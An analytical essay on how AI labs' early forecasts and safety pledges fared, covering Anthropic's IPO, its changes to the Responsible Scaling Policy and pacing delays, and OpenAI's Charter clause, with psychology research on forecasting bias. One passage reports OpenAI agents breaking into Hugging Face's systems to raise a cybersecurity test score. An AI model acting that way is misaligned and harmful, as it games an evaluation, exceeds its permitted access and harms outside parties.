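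Anthropic depends on revenue more because of the computing it has agreed to buy than because of its present costs. It had about $131 billion when it filed its prospectus in October, and it raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November. At its 2026 rate of spending, that would cover its operating costs for more than four years without any customers. But it has also signed computing contracts worth at least $441 billion, which it can pay for only if its revenue keeps growing.

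Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and ended the day with a market value of about $1.76 trillion. Nine days later, Nolan reported that it had fallen closer to $1 trillion. By December 4 the shares were 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini, which implies a value of more than $2 trillion.

The founders are not known to have ruled out going public, so the offering does not count as a failed forecast. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and some of Nolan's sources doubted that its early culture could survive in a large public company. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it had sometimes struggled to preserve that culture as it grew.

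### Safe Superintelligence

SSI's founders announced the strictest plan of any laboratory to put off making money. When they launched it in June 2024, Sutskever said its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. He had helped write OpenAI's 2019 post, so he knew how quickly a laboratory could abandon such a plan.

Sutskever was less strict by November 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. He said that AI was returning to an "age of research", in which adding more data and computing power would no longer bring the advances it once had, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？投资人爆料* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That view supports SSI's plan, because a laboratory that needs new ideas more than hardware can go longer without revenue. But he also told Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. He gave two reasons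 why SSI might change course: superintelligence could take a long time to build, and it would be valuable for the world to have contact with the most powerful AI before then.

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, then wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model, and his firm is one of SSI's backers, so he had a reason to create excitement. Globes reported that SSI had raised $7 billion by then. The company is not known to have released a model by early December.

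So far, SSI has done what Sutskever said it would. It has gone two and a half years without a product, longer than Anthropic did but not as long as OpenAI, which began selling access to GPT-3 after four and a half years. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no revenue, and Dina reported Nvidia's investment a year later. OpenAI's founders had no comparable backing in 2017, so SSI may have held off on a product as much because of generous investors as because of its founders' resolve.

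If SSI releases a model, the fairest test of the 2024 forecast is whether SSI itself calls the model a superintelligence. If SSI does not call it one, the forecast will have failed, even if the model is free. Whether SSI has become a commercial laboratory depends instead on whether it charges for the model and comes to rely on the money.

### Was revenue a means to the mission?

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend their commercial growth as a way of paying for their missions. The argument has four premises:

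1. To help make advanced AI safe and beneficial, a laboratory has to build frontier systems itself.
2. Building them costs far more than donors will give.
3. Only investors and customers can provide enough money.
4. A laboratory that takes their money can still put its mission first when the two conflict.

OpenAI's Charter says OpenAI must build frontier systems itself because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". But it also says OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed, so OpenAI could have pursued the same mission as a small research group assisting a larger one. Some critics think building such systems makes matters worse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". Anthropic answers that it can make its rivals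 compete on safety by showing them that careful development is compatible with commercial success.

The premise about cost is the best supported. OpenAI received about $133 million from donors in five years, and now spends more than that in a day.

A government could also have afforded to fund OpenAI, and Brockman's 2017 plan ended with OpenAI becoming a government project. But no government is known to have offered, while Microsoft and others were eager to invest. The claim that only investors and customers could have paid is therefore too strong, but it is close enough to the truth to explain what OpenAI did.

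The dispute is mostly about whether a laboratory can sell products and still put its mission first. Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse if licensing went against the mission. OpenAI had no customers then, so this was easy to say. As revenue grows, a company hires people and orders computing power expecting the revenue to continue. Refusing to sell something then means breaking contracts or dismissing staff, including the people who work on safety. The leaders may care about the mission as much as ever, but acting on it becomes much harder. Karpathy foresaw part of this in 2018, when he warned that investors in a for-profit OpenAI "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions".

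A defender of the laboratories could reply that any source of funding makes an organization somewhat dependent on it. Musk, for example, used his donations as leverage in the 2017 negotiations. A company with millions of customers can survive losing any one of them, and Anthropic, which nearly covers its costs, can turn down an investor more easily than OpenAI can.

This is a fair point about investors and donors, but customers can exert pressure without demanding anything. Forlini reported that *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources blamed OpenAI's flat revenue at least partly on the poor reception of one model, GPT-6.2. If one disappointing release can stop a laboratory's growth, the laboratory has a strong reason to hurry the next one.

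The argument also leaves founders free to make opposite choices. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and gave safety as a reason to stay private. The next day Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down, and two months later he took Anthropic public. Both men can say they were serving their missions. An outsider learns more from cases where a laboratory had to choose between revenue and keeping a commitment not to do something.

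## Pledges to hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would slow down, stop, or let a competitor go first in some circumstances. A laboratory that makes such a pledge doesn't have to give anything up until those circumstances arise, when it may have to give up a great deal. OpenAI made the most drastic pledge in 2018, before it had investors or anything to sell.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

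In its Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

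The Charter's wording, "we commit", makes this a commitment rather than an intention, and OpenAI later encouraged people to rely on it. In the post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed the clause as a way of aligning its incentives with a good outcome, alongside the cap on investors' returns, which it has since removed.

The clause does not say who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, whether it is ahead, and how likely it is to succeed within two years. By default OpenAI would decide, and it would have a strong reason to find that the clause did not apply. Microsoft obtained an independent panel to verify any claim that OpenAI had built AGI, but nobody with Microsoft's bargaining power has a similar interest in the promise to stop competing.

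The phrase "before we do" is also ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster gives Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI 55%. If the clause applies whenever a careful rival is ahead and has passed 50%, OpenAI should stop. If it applies only when the rival is close and OpenAI is not, OpenAI can continue, because it is close too. The leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other, so the second reading would almost never require OpenAI to do anything.

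Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes an article arguing that OpenAI should now give up the race to Anthropic. The article contends that Anthropic is the kind of project the Charter describes, because of its safety-focused culture and its method of training models on written principles. There is a reasonable case that Anthropic is close enough to AGI and far enough ahead of OpenAI. But many people who worry about AI would deny that Anthropic is safety-conscious, and OpenAI could cite them as a reason not to step aside.

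OpenAI might find the promise hard to keep even if it wanted to, because antitrust law restricts agreements between a market's largest companies to stop competing. The Charter did not mention this problem, which would have seemed remote for a nonprofit with no products.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out its promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer do so. That may be right, but OpenAI's website still carried the 2018 Charter afterward, with the promise intact. Omitting the promise from the new principles did not cancel it, though OpenAI would have had good reason to repeat it if it still felt bound.

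Altman had hinted at a reason on his blog that month, writing that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. If several organizations build AGI at about the same time, there is no single winner for OpenAI to assist. But OpenAI made the promise because it feared a race, and it correctly forecast one.

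### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic's published wording stopped short of a promise not to advance the frontier, though critics often accuse the company of breaking one. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It was releasing Claude in 2023 because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

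These statements describe a wish, a publishing policy and one past decision, and none of them rules out having the best model. The decision was still a sacrifice, because it let OpenAI release ChatGPT first and win most of the early users.

Some people remember hearing more in private. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and said it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4, users of the forum LessWrong discussed an account from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, who had reportedly understood from Dario Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen then recalled talking with Amodei in October 2022 and getting a similar impression, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only those that did not push competitors to go faster.

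The published wording is known exactly, but it is narrow. The recollections are specific, broadly agree, and fit what Anthropic did with the first Claude. However, they describe impressions rather than exact words, Branwen wrote about 17 months after his conversation, and he already knew of Moskovitz's account. The recollections are fairly good evidence that Amodei let some people believe Anthropic would hold back, but weak evidence that he promised it. Anthropic is not known to have put such a promise in writing, though its founders' private messages, unlike those of OpenAI's founders, have not come out in a lawsuit.

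Anthropic says it has always had to balance two aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic can influence other companies more if it is the leader, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has tried to deal with this tension for six years, making many mistakes and at many points giving up revenue or much of its lead. This account is compatible with Anthropic having been cautious in 2022, but it fits poorly with a policy of letting others go first, since it gives the company a reason to want the lead.

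Karpf (2026), whose *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* criticizes Anthropic, judged that the company had taken the lead in the race by September 2026. Anthropic filed a prospectus the next month. According to Mowshowitz, it shows that the company's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If Moskovitz and Branwen understood Amodei correctly, what he told them was a very poor guide to what Anthropic would do.

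### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a much clearer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy set a limit on how dangerous a model could become before the company needed stronger safeguards, and required Anthropic to pause if a model reached that limit before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

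Anthropic has changed the policy many times. The table lists the revisions that most affected its earlier promises, with the reasons it gave in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A general argument that a model is safe enough replaced fixed tests, and the interval between full assessments grew from three months to six | Good tests changed quickly, and short deadlines left little time to improve them |
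| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | The rule added unnecessary complexity |
| May 2025 | Security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | The dangers in question depended little on theft by employees |
| February 2026 | Industry recommendations, company goals and narrower promises replaced the commitment to pause | A company that paused alone might make the world less safe |
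| April 2026 | Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too | This clarified the existing policy |
| July 2026 | AI's help with research would cross the danger threshold only if it sped up overall progress | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Most of the early changes are defensible individually. Anthropic had written detailed rules for a science of testing that barely existed, and some of them turned out to be impractical. The May 2025 change is harder to accept because it relaxed a security standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model released under that standard. Anthropic's reason for the change was plausible, since a terrorist could more easily trick a public model than recruit an employee to steal one. But the timing gives outsiders little reason to rely on Anthropic's future requirements.

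The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says "The brake was gone" and notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise.

Anthropic does not deny that it withdrew the commitment. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one company paused while others continued, the world could end up worse off. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," it says, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic still recommends strict safeguards for the industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

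This is a serious argument, and it would apply to any laboratory. Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors and no law required them to pause. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise because it forecast that keeping it would do harm, before anyone could see whether it would.

Anthropic says that the 2023 policy, while it lasted, pushed the company to finish difficult safety work on time. This is plausible, since missing a deadline would have meant a pause.

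### What Anthropic still promises

The revised policy contains two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times what they cost. A model also qualifies if AI's help with research could plausibly explain a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress that Anthropic has either observed or expects.

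Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. The delay lasts until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

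Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. OpenAI's Charter, read narrowly, requires OpenAI to stop only when a careful rival is well ahead, and Anthropic's first promise requires Anthropic to wait only when it is well ahead itself. Amodei describes roughly such a race when he says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition is most likely to make the two companies hurry when they are close together, and neither has clearly promised to slow down then.

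Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate. But if their argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report containing that argument. The company also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that neither promise covers, but does not commit to it.

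The new policy relies more on published goals, and Anthropic has met at least one early. In February 2026, it set a goal of having an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards by January 1, 2027. The method had to work at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic graded the result itself, but it had set a date and a definition of success in advance, which makes this a better forecast than most in its industry. However, meeting the goal did not require Anthropic to give up any advantage over competitors.

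### Slowing down in 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two to stop training in 2026, but not because of its Charter. That summer a group of its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks (Kahn, 2026). Altman later said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

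Anthropic made temporary changes to its pace around the end of August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

In September Amodei called for a general slowdown because he was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by how quickly AI had begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. His company had promised that year to pause under set conditions, but the promise covered only models that could cause a catastrophe, so he could have believed both that a pause was pointless then and that one might be necessary later.

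The essay committed Anthropic to taking only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators about the same access as employees. Companies would have to agree on limits to the pace of progress, in some cases with government help, and governments would have to negotiate with China. In October Mowshowitz likewise concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that pacing the frontier was "not something they will do on their own".

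A month later Anthropic did slow down on its own, at least slightly. Amodei announced on November 30 that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

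Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models while its safety measures caught up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how quickly AI might advance, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives this as a median estimate, though Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already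 have, then use the better methods when the training run starts.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. These results depend on the model's assumptions, so they don't independently confirm Lifland's estimates.

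Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, whereas Amodei hoped in his September essay that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". The 14 days Anthropic will wait on its own is roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it wants required of everyone. This fits the reasoning in its revised policy, but it also shows how little the company now thinks it can slow down by itself. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometers per hour instead of 90. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

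Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. He and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. If Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is three months, releasing its next model six weeks late would use up half of that lead and might lose customers. But the delay would hardly slow the laboratory's research, so it would hardly change the date when AI becomes dangerous. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to make its model harder to steal and more reliable, which was the main reason it wanted the time.

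Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was now using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick, and a third pointed out that Anthropic had also moved many researchers from improving models to safety work. The outside evaluators may eventually be able to settle such questions.

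Investors did not seem to think the delay would hurt the company. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85 (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Investors may have liked the improved security, or the prospect of laws that would slow competitors too. The delay restrained the company less than the 2023 promise, which could have stopped development until the safeguards were ready.

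Still, Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus was a little too pessimistic. Less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic accepted a delay that no law required and no competitor had asked for. It had not promised to do so, and it had never had to break the earlier promise it withdrew.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Critics say that a company as worried about AI as Anthropic should not be leading its development. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement about the risks the company was taking. By the following week, more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the statement in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, an article in the center's own newsletter. Critics could also point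 to Anthropic's prospectus, which told investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

When Anthropic suggested a global arrangement to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but argues that the industry should not police itself and that the company winning the race should certainly not set the speed of the race.

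Anthropic plans to make rivals compete on safety, which it calls a "race to the top". Amodei says this means leaving competitors worse off if they don't copy careful practices, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

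This could work well for practices that are much less of a burden than losing good staff, such as publishing safety research or admitting evaluators. Slowing down is different, because a competitor that refuses to copy Anthropic gains ground. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause on the assumption that competitors might not follow its example. It is hard to argue both that the race to the top is powerful and that a careful company would be left behind.

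Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the hiring effect is real and usually good. But he thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so encouraging others to match both its speed and its standards is bad on balance. He also points out that a company in second place can run a race to the top, which Amodei concedes, though he says the effect is weaker. Amodei's argument therefore justifies staying close to the frontier better than it justifies leading, and staying close is roughly what Moskovitz and Branwen thought he had in mind.

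Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but he has also pledged that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This pledge is broader than anything in the current Responsible Scaling Policy because it would apply however close the race was. However, it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they would have to change their minds while running a company whose value depends on continuing.

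## Which errors are systematic, and why

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months before the company withdrew it, and OpenAI's plan to have no commercial products lasted less than four years. These changes could be unrelated. If founders' errors are systematic, though, most should be in the same direction, and the same kinds of statement should fail at different laboratories.

The table lists 27 entries from the laboratories' first four years or so. "Rosy" means the organization turned out smaller, slower, costlier, more closed, more commercial or less constrained than the statement implied, and "gloomy" means the opposite. A number counts as right if it was within a third of the outcome. The table leaves out forecasts whose conditions never held, such as Musk's 0%, and promises that nobody has tested, such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing.

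| Subject | Organization | Statement | Audience | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | OpenAI | 7 to 10 people to start | Private | 6 months | Right |
| Size | OpenAI | $100 million raised | Private | No date | Right |
| Size | OpenAI | $1 billion committed | Public | No date | Rosy |
| Size | OpenAI | Little of the $1 billion spent soon | Public | A few years | Right |
| Size | OpenAI | 80, 100 and 120 staff | Private | 6 to 18 months | Right |
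| Size | OpenAI | 200, 300 and 900 staff | Private | 2 to 3 years | Rosy |
| Size | OpenAI | At most $18 million for computing | Private | 1 year | Rosy |
| Size | OpenAI | Tens of millions more in donations | Private | No date | Right |
| Size | OpenAI | No Google-scale capital without Tesla | Private | 10 years | Gloomy |
| Size | OpenAI | Billions a year needed at once | Private | Immediate | Gloomy |
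| Control | OpenAI | A foundation owns the technology | Private | No date | Rosy |
| Control | OpenAI | A for-profit company from 2018 | Private | 6 months | Rosy (late) |
| Control | Anthropic | The trust elects a board majority | Public | 4 years | Right |
| Control | Anthropic | Later investors keep a board seat | Public | No date | Rosy |
| Control | xAI | Benefit corporation | Public | No date | Rosy |
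| Openness | OpenAI | Less sharing of science later | Private | No date | Right |
| Openness | OpenAI | Less publishing later | Public | No date | Right |
| Openness | OpenAI | All benefits of research given away | Public | No date | Rosy |
| Openness | OpenAI | Nothing kept private for private benefit | Public | No date | Rosy |
| Openness | xAI | Grok 3 released | Public | 6 months | Rosy |
| Openness | DeepSeek | Would not become closed | Public | No date | Right so far |
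| Commerce | OpenAI | No commercial products | Tax authority | No date | Rosy |
| Commerce | OpenAI | No return until AGI | Public | No date | Rosy |
| Commerce | OpenAI | Perhaps licensing before AGI | Private | No date | Right |
| Commerce | Anthropic | Research first, business later | Public | No date | Right |
| Commerce | SSI | No product before superintelligence | Public | No date | Right so far |
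| Restraint | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Public | No date | Rosy |

Twelve entries were right, 13 were rosy and two were gloomy. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least 13 of the 15 would be rosy only about once in 270 tries. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, which they aren't, because the same few people made many of them. Several rosy entries were intentions or commitments, so they show how far a listener could have relied on the founders, not how often the founders lied.

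The clearest pattern is that founders overestimated how unusual their organizations would be. In five entries, they forecast a move toward ordinary business: less sharing, less publishing, licensing, a for-profit company, and research followed by products. All five forecasts came true, though the for-profit company came late. In ten entries, they forecast that a laboratory would keep or acquire an unusual feature, such as a foundation that owned the technology or a rule requiring the laboratory to pause. Seven of those forecasts had failed by the end of 2026, five at OpenAI and one each at xAI and Anthropic.

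The three statements that have held are the majority for Anthropic's trust, DeepSeek's openness and SSI's refusal to sell anything early, though the last two are still recent. A statement with no end date can fail in any year, so even a modest yearly risk adds up. If a laboratory had a 20% chance each year of dropping such a plan, only about half of these plans would survive three years (0.8³ = 0.51). SSI had kept its plan for two and a half years by December 2026, but OpenAI's plan to have no commercial products also looked accurate at that age.

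Other patterns are based on OpenAI alone, which supplied 19 of the 27 entries, including all 12 private ones. Six of its 12 private entries were right, compared with two of its seven public ones, counting the tax application as public. No other laboratory's founders have had their emails published in a lawsuit, so nobody can check whether the same gap exists elsewhere. The litigants also chose which of OpenAI's messages to release. DeepMind has no entries because its 2014 agreement with Google was about AGI and remains untested.

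Errors in OpenAI's forecasts also grew with time. Brockman's staffing forecast was about twice the actual figure after one year and nearly five times after two, because an error in a growth rate compounds. Elsewhere, short-term forecasts could also be wrong. Musk missed his date for Grok 3 even though he had set it only six months ahead and controlled the release.

### Four explanations

One explanation is that founders were honestly too optimistic. If so, the forecasts they gave each other should be about as optimistic as the ones they gave the public, since they would have believed both.

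The less charitable explanation is that founders knowingly overstated their forecasts to attract recruits, donors or goodwill. If so, their private forecasts would have been more accurate than their public ones.

Competition for capital explains why the organizations changed, but not why the founders misjudged them. Training frontier models costs so much that any laboratory that does it must satisfy investors and customers. If competition for capital is the main cause of the changes, laboratories that began with different legal forms should have become more alike.

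The last explanation is selection. Perhaps many laboratories kept their original structure but stayed small, so few people study them. The failures would then be real, but they would be weak evidence about laboratories in general.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Founders could have been sincerely surprised by how much capital they needed, for example, and then exaggerated to raise it.

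### Honest optimism

The planning fallacy is the best-studied kind of honest optimism about one's own projects. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students finishing honors theses when they would submit them. The students predicted 34 days on average, and those who finished took an average of 56. Four had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they gave for if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

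The predictions were still informative. Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. So someone who misjudges how long projects will take can still predict which one will take longest.

In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting. The students mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned how long similar work had taken them before. They blamed past delays on unusual events they did not expect to recur. When the researchers told students to connect their past experience to the new task, the bias disappeared. According to *Backward planning*, researchers have since found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and office work.

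OpenAI's private technical forecasts were much the same. In a July 2017 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever reported that a simulated robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube and wrote, "Physical robot will do same in September". In December 2018, Altman expected to demonstrate the physical robot solving the cube in the first quarter of 2019. OpenAI announced that result in October 2019, 25 months after Sutskever's date. Sutskever also wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved" and AI should prove a long-standing theorem. Neither had happened by July 2020.

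The Rubik's cube forecast seems unlikely to have been a deception. Sutskever sent Musk updates every two weeks, so Musk would soon find out if the robot was late. The updates also admitted problems. In one, Sutskever wrote of a project on learning new games quickly that "we're not where we want to be". Someone trying to mislead a donor would have done better to give vaguer dates and admit fewer problems.

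Brockman's hiring plan has the same weakness as the students' predictions. He introduced it with a list of what OpenAI had to build over three years (custom hardware, a huge data center and the best software team) and did not mention how fast the staff had been growing. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve AI safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, but it did not do so.

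Entrepreneurs are also known for rating their own chances above those of similar businesses. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently started or bought a business for *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). On average, the owners put their own odds of success at 8.1 out of 10 and those of businesses like theirs at 5.9. A third put their own odds at 10 out of 10. Owners with little education, experience or capital were about as confident as better-prepared owners.

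Earlier studies had found that 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. That suggests many of the owners were too confident, but Cooper and colleagues did not follow them to find out, and selling a business is not always a failure.

This research only partly fits the AI founders. Some were confident. On OpenAI's launch day, Musk told the new team that it was "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", then added, "I like the odds." But drafts of the launch post described the outcome as uncertain, Altman told early investors never to expect a profit, and Musk later became far too pessimistic. OpenAI's founders erred more in judging what kind of organization would succeed than in overestimating their chances of success.

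### Seeing the pressure on other people

Research on how people predict their own moral behavior is closer to the founders' situation. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports that 83% said they would, while students expected only 56% of their peers to buy one. In the end, 43% did. In a game where players could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% expected to cooperate. Players predicted that 64% of others would, and 61% actually did.

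In a third experiment, students who had just earned a $5 fee said they would give about half of it to charity and guessed that others would give $1.80, according to Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001). Those who actually faced the choice gave $1.53 on average. Their donations totaled $19.89, so there were only 13 of them, and the result is much weaker alone than alongside the other experiments.

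Dunning thinks people understand that circumstances influence behavior but exempt themselves. He and a colleague described an experiment to students in which someone spills a box of jigsaw pieces in front of either one person or a group of three. The students said they would be about 90% likely to help in both cases. They expected the presence of a group to reduce other people's helping by 22 percentage points. When the researchers staged the accident, helping fell by 27.

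In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman discounted Musk's stated intention to give up control and predicted his behavior from the situation he would be in. They did not apply the same reasoning to a charity whose leaders would need billions of dollars. They came close when they admitted in their letter that the prospect of a financial return had influenced them, but two days later they told Zilis that they wanted to continue as a nonprofit.

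Outsiders, including Karpathy and the critics of OpenAI's 2019 restructuring, also noticed the pressure. But in the last of the planning fallacy experiments, people were too pessimistic about when someone else would finish a task, so outsiders are not better forecasters in general. Both pessimistic forecasts in the tally came from Musk, who based one on Karpathy's email.

The founders' forecasts also differed greatly from the students' predictions about daffodils. The students were predicting a single choice that each would make alone within weeks, while the founders were predicting what a growing group, including people they had not yet hired, would do over many years. The experiments make it plausible that sincere founders would overestimate their own restraint, but they cannot show how much of any particular error came from that tendency.

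### Strategic overstatement

Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades studying how to tell optimism from lying in large construction projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels worth $90 billion. Estimates were too low for 86% of the projects, and actual costs were on average 28% higher than estimated. If the estimates had been honest guesses about an uncertain future, they should have been too high about as often as too low.

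Optimism could also produce errors on one side, but the estimates had not improved in 70 years, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought it unlikely that a whole profession would fool itself for that long. They concluded that planners probably lied to get projects approved, though they said they had no final proof. In earlier interviews, planners had told the researcher Martin Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) adds that forecasters, when asked, do not name optimism as a main cause of their errors, though they might be unaware of it.

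The argument from 70 years without improvement is weaker than it looks, because people can know that their plans usually slip and still believe the current one. The students with late theses, for example, had plenty of experience with late work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo made a similar objection in 2003. Errors can also be one-sided without lies or optimism. If planners make honest mistakes in both directions but governments approve the projects that look cheapest, the approved projects will mostly be ones whose costs were underestimated.

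Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later discussed their disagreement at length and decided that both were right. Flyvbjerg (2021) explains in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* that optimism is nearly always present, while deliberate distortion grows with the stakes and the pressure to win approval. On that view, Sutskever's date for the Rubik's cube should mostly reflect optimism, and OpenAI's $1 billion announcement mostly strategy.

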